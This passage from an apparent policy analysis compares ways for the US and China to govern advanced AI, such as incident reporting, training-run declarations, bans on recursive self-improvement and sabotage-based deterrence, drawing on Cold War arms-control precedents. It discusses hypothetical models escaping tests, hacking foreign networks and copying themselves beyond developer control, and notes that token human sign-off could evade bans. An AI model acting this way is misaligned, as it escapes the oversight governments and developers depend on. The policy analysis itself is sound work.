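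The channel also needs people to run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines expertise in testing models with national-security authority, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to the top leaders. So far a finance minister and a vice-premier in charge of trade have led the talks. They give the channel access to both leaders, but a trade delegation is poorly equipped to judge at short notice whether a strange attack on a power grid came from a runaway model.

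### Reporting incidents

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for notification and response, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, the intrusion might look just like an operation by an American spy agency. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation, but a government that had attacked on purpose could also issue one and blame a runaway model. The warning would therefore need evidence, such as the developer's logs, which might reveal what the model could do.

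A government also has reasons to keep quiet about an incident. Suppose admitting one does it 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and getting caught hiding one does 6. It is then better off reporting only if the other side has more than a one-in-three chance of finding out anyway. The chance will often be lower for accidents inside a laboratory, though these may be the best early evidence that developers are losing control.

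In the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They defined the incident by its possible consequence, so they didn't need to list the ways a weapon might go wrong. An AI version could cover any model, regardless of its intelligence, that enters another country's computers without permission or copies itself to machines its developer doesn't control.

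### Declaring large training runs

Advance notice of missile tests is the nearest precedent for declaring training runs in advance. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have given each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and expected impact areas. In September 2024 China gave the United States some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. A declaration for AI could similarly give a training run's start date, location and planned number of computing operations.

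The governments would have to agree on a threshold and on what counts towards it, but not on whether the resulting model would be superintelligent. The sceptical government described earlier could accept a declaration more easily than a ban, because a declaration wouldn't require it to stop anything.

Missile launch notices are easy to trust because satellites detect the heat of every large launch, so the other side knows at once if a launch was not announced. A training run is much harder to detect, especially if the developer spreads it over many small sites.

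### Banning what AI does

The understandings on military decisions restrict what a government lets AI do, however capable the AI is. Similar rules could forbid using AI to attack hospitals or power grids. Governments would still have to define the forbidden act, but they have more experience defining attacks than defining intelligence.

Many proposed "red lines" for AI mix behaviour with capability. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several, including that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. The words "be able to" make this a rule about capability, so inspectors would have to test for an ability that the model may never have used. A ban only on the act of self-copying would be easier to judge, but enforcement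 might come too late, because nobody may be able to recall the copies.

Victims will notice some breaches of behavioural rules, such as one that causes a blackout, although it may take months to establish who was behind it and whether AI was responsible. A breach of the human-control rules would usually be invisible from outside. During the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could order a nuclear launch if an attack cut off the leadership. The Western public did not learn of it until the 1990s. Perimeter seems to have kept a few officers in the chain of command, but it would have looked the same from outside if software had replaced them.

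Behavioural rules do little to prevent the worst case, because a government that has lost control of its AI can't keep a promise that the AI won't attack anyone.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

In November Casar, who had introduced the ban on superintelligence with Sanders, told the magazine Reason that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Researchers who fear an intelligence explosion might support the narrower ban, and so might sceptics such as Narayanan. A government that expects to win the race and keep control would be harder to persuade, because it might be relying on automated research to win.

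Lawmakers would have to decide how much of the research people must do. AI already does a large share of the research at leading companies, so a ban on any AI contribution would outlaw current practice. A company could easily evade a ban on fully automated research by having one employee approve every experiment its AI designs. If the AI designs 1,000 experiments a week, an employee working 40 hours has 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little time to understand the proposal.

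Outside inspectors would find violations of the ban very hard to detect. A power sensor may show that chips are training a model, but not whether a person or another model designed the training. Inspectors would need the company's research records and interviews with its staff. With that access, the ban would cover much more of the danger than incident reports would. It would still allow people to build a superintelligence slowly, by doing the research themselves.

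### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would commit governments to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Compact does not need a definition of superintelligence, and it covers more subjects than the US-China channel. But "independent checks" could mean checks by anyone from a hired auditor to a foreign inspector, and a government can claim that humans oversee its AI whether they review every action or can only shut it down.

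At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed on broad principles, such as that AI should be safe and human-centric, but none of them had to change a project. Two summits later, in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The G20 normally works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain would be asking other countries for commitments that it has not yet written into its own law.

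Disclosure may be the most useful part. If the Compact set a common form and deadline for reporting incidents, countries outside the US-China channel could also learn of them. Australia, for example, had a direct interest in what OpenAI's model did in June.

### Threats instead of agreements

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb it only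 as a last resort. The threat of sabotage should deter each state from trying to get too far ahead.

Deterrence avoids much of what makes treaties difficult, because no government has to sign anything or let inspectors in. A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects even if the rival thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think data centres are vulnerable enough that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the present situation.

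But a state has to decide when to carry out its threat. Suppose it would lose 100 if a rival gained permanent dominance, and would lose 30 by sabotaging the rival's project, including the risk of war that follows. It sabotages the project if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 30%. Now suppose the rival puts that chance at 10% and assumes everyone else does too, while the threatening state puts it at 40%. The rival continues because it believes it is safe, and the threatening state sabotages the project. This happens without either state bluffing or being reckless, because they disagree about whether the project is a bid for superintelligence. Two parties to a vague treaty might have the same disagreement, but it would lead to a legal dispute instead of sabotage.

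Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger, because a government knows when someone has launched missiles at it. MAIM is closer to a preventive strike, such as Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Historians still argue over how close the reactor had brought Iraq to a bomb, and Iraq expanded its secret nuclear programme afterwards.

Supporters can reply that some vagueness is useful, since a government that doesn't know where the line is may stay well short of it. This is plausible for a single dramatic step, but AI improves in many small ones. Each new model is only slightly better than one the rival has already tolerated, so it is never obvious which model should trigger an attack. Schelling called the gradual erosion of an opponent's commitments "salami tactics" and thought that conspicuous lines were the best protection against it.

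Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise governments to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, to make the steps of escalation clear, and to be more transparent. To do this, governments would need something close to the declarations and inspections described above. A declared training threshold, for instance, would help both sides recognise what would trigger the threatened response, and the threat would give states a reason to make declarations.

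### The options side by side

| Option | Needs a shared view of superintelligence? | Main term to define | Could others see a breach? | Danger covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | No | "Incident" | Only if they learn of the incident some other way | Accidents that look like attacks |
| Declaring training runs | No | What counts towards the total | Very large runs at one site, probably; scattered ones, rarely | Surprise, but it stops nothing |
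| Human control of military force | No | "Major", "involved" | Hardly ever | War started by a machine's error |
| Bans on other harmful acts | No | Each act | Often, but only after the harm | The listed acts, while people keep control |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Partly | How much people must do | Not without access to research records | An intelligence explosion, but not slower routes |
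| Manchester Compact | No | "Oversight", "independent" | Not while it consists of principles | Many dangers, but only lightly |
| Threat of sabotage | In practice, yes | "Bid for dominance" | Depends on spying | A race for dominance, at some risk of war |

The options that need the least agreement about superintelligence also do the least to prevent it. The ban on recursive self-improvement is a partial exception because some sceptics support it, but it needs the most intrusive inspection.

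### Do small steps lead to limits?

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. They agreed on a teleprinter link in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than seven weeks later. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that US aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

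A hotline works only if the other side answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them. Norway announced a research rocket in advance in January 1995, but the notice never reached Russia's radar operators, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

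Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks have lasted, but with gaps. China suspended them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. AI developers could release several generations of models during a similar gap in AI talks.

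The best case for small steps comes from Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The promise was voluntary, and in 1981 the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near Poland without giving the number of troops. In 1986 the same countries adopted stricter rules in Stockholm, which required 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops and let each country demand inspections that the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and that December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which included inspections on Soviet soil.

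The earlier steps gave officials practice with notices and inspections, and probably made the later ones less alarming. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted both agreements, so the notifications may have made limits easier to negotiate without being the reason anyone wanted them.

Notifications can continue for decades without leading to limits. India and Pakistan have a military hotline, tell each other about ballistic missile tests, and have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992. They have never agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, and each now has more than 150 warheads.

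Small steps could replace limits, by letting leaders claim success and relieving public pressure to do more. The partial test ban of 1963 is the best evidence for this. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and the superpowers then carried out about two-thirds of all their nuclear tests underground. A comprehensive ban took another 33 years. Still, the superpowers had failed to agree on inspections for a comprehensive ban, so the alternative in 1963 may have been no ban.

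The AI talks could follow the same pattern. Bessent called the understanding on military decisions one of the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip, although it requires no visible change from either country. Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Other analysts in the same report thought modest steps could lead to closer diplomatic ties. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

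Incident reports could help governments agree on limits in a way that hotlines did not. The American and Soviet governments already knew what a nuclear explosion would do, whereas today's governments disagree about whether AI is likely to escape human control. The Chinese post about the November agenda makes the related point that without notifications there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Shared reports of models escaping their developers' control could raise a confident government's estimate of the danger, and in the earlier model a higher estimate was enough to make such a government sign a halt. A long record with few serious incidents could have the opposite effect.

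Time is the main difficulty. Europe took 11 years to move from voluntary notices to compulsory inspections, and the AI channel still has no published definition of an incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
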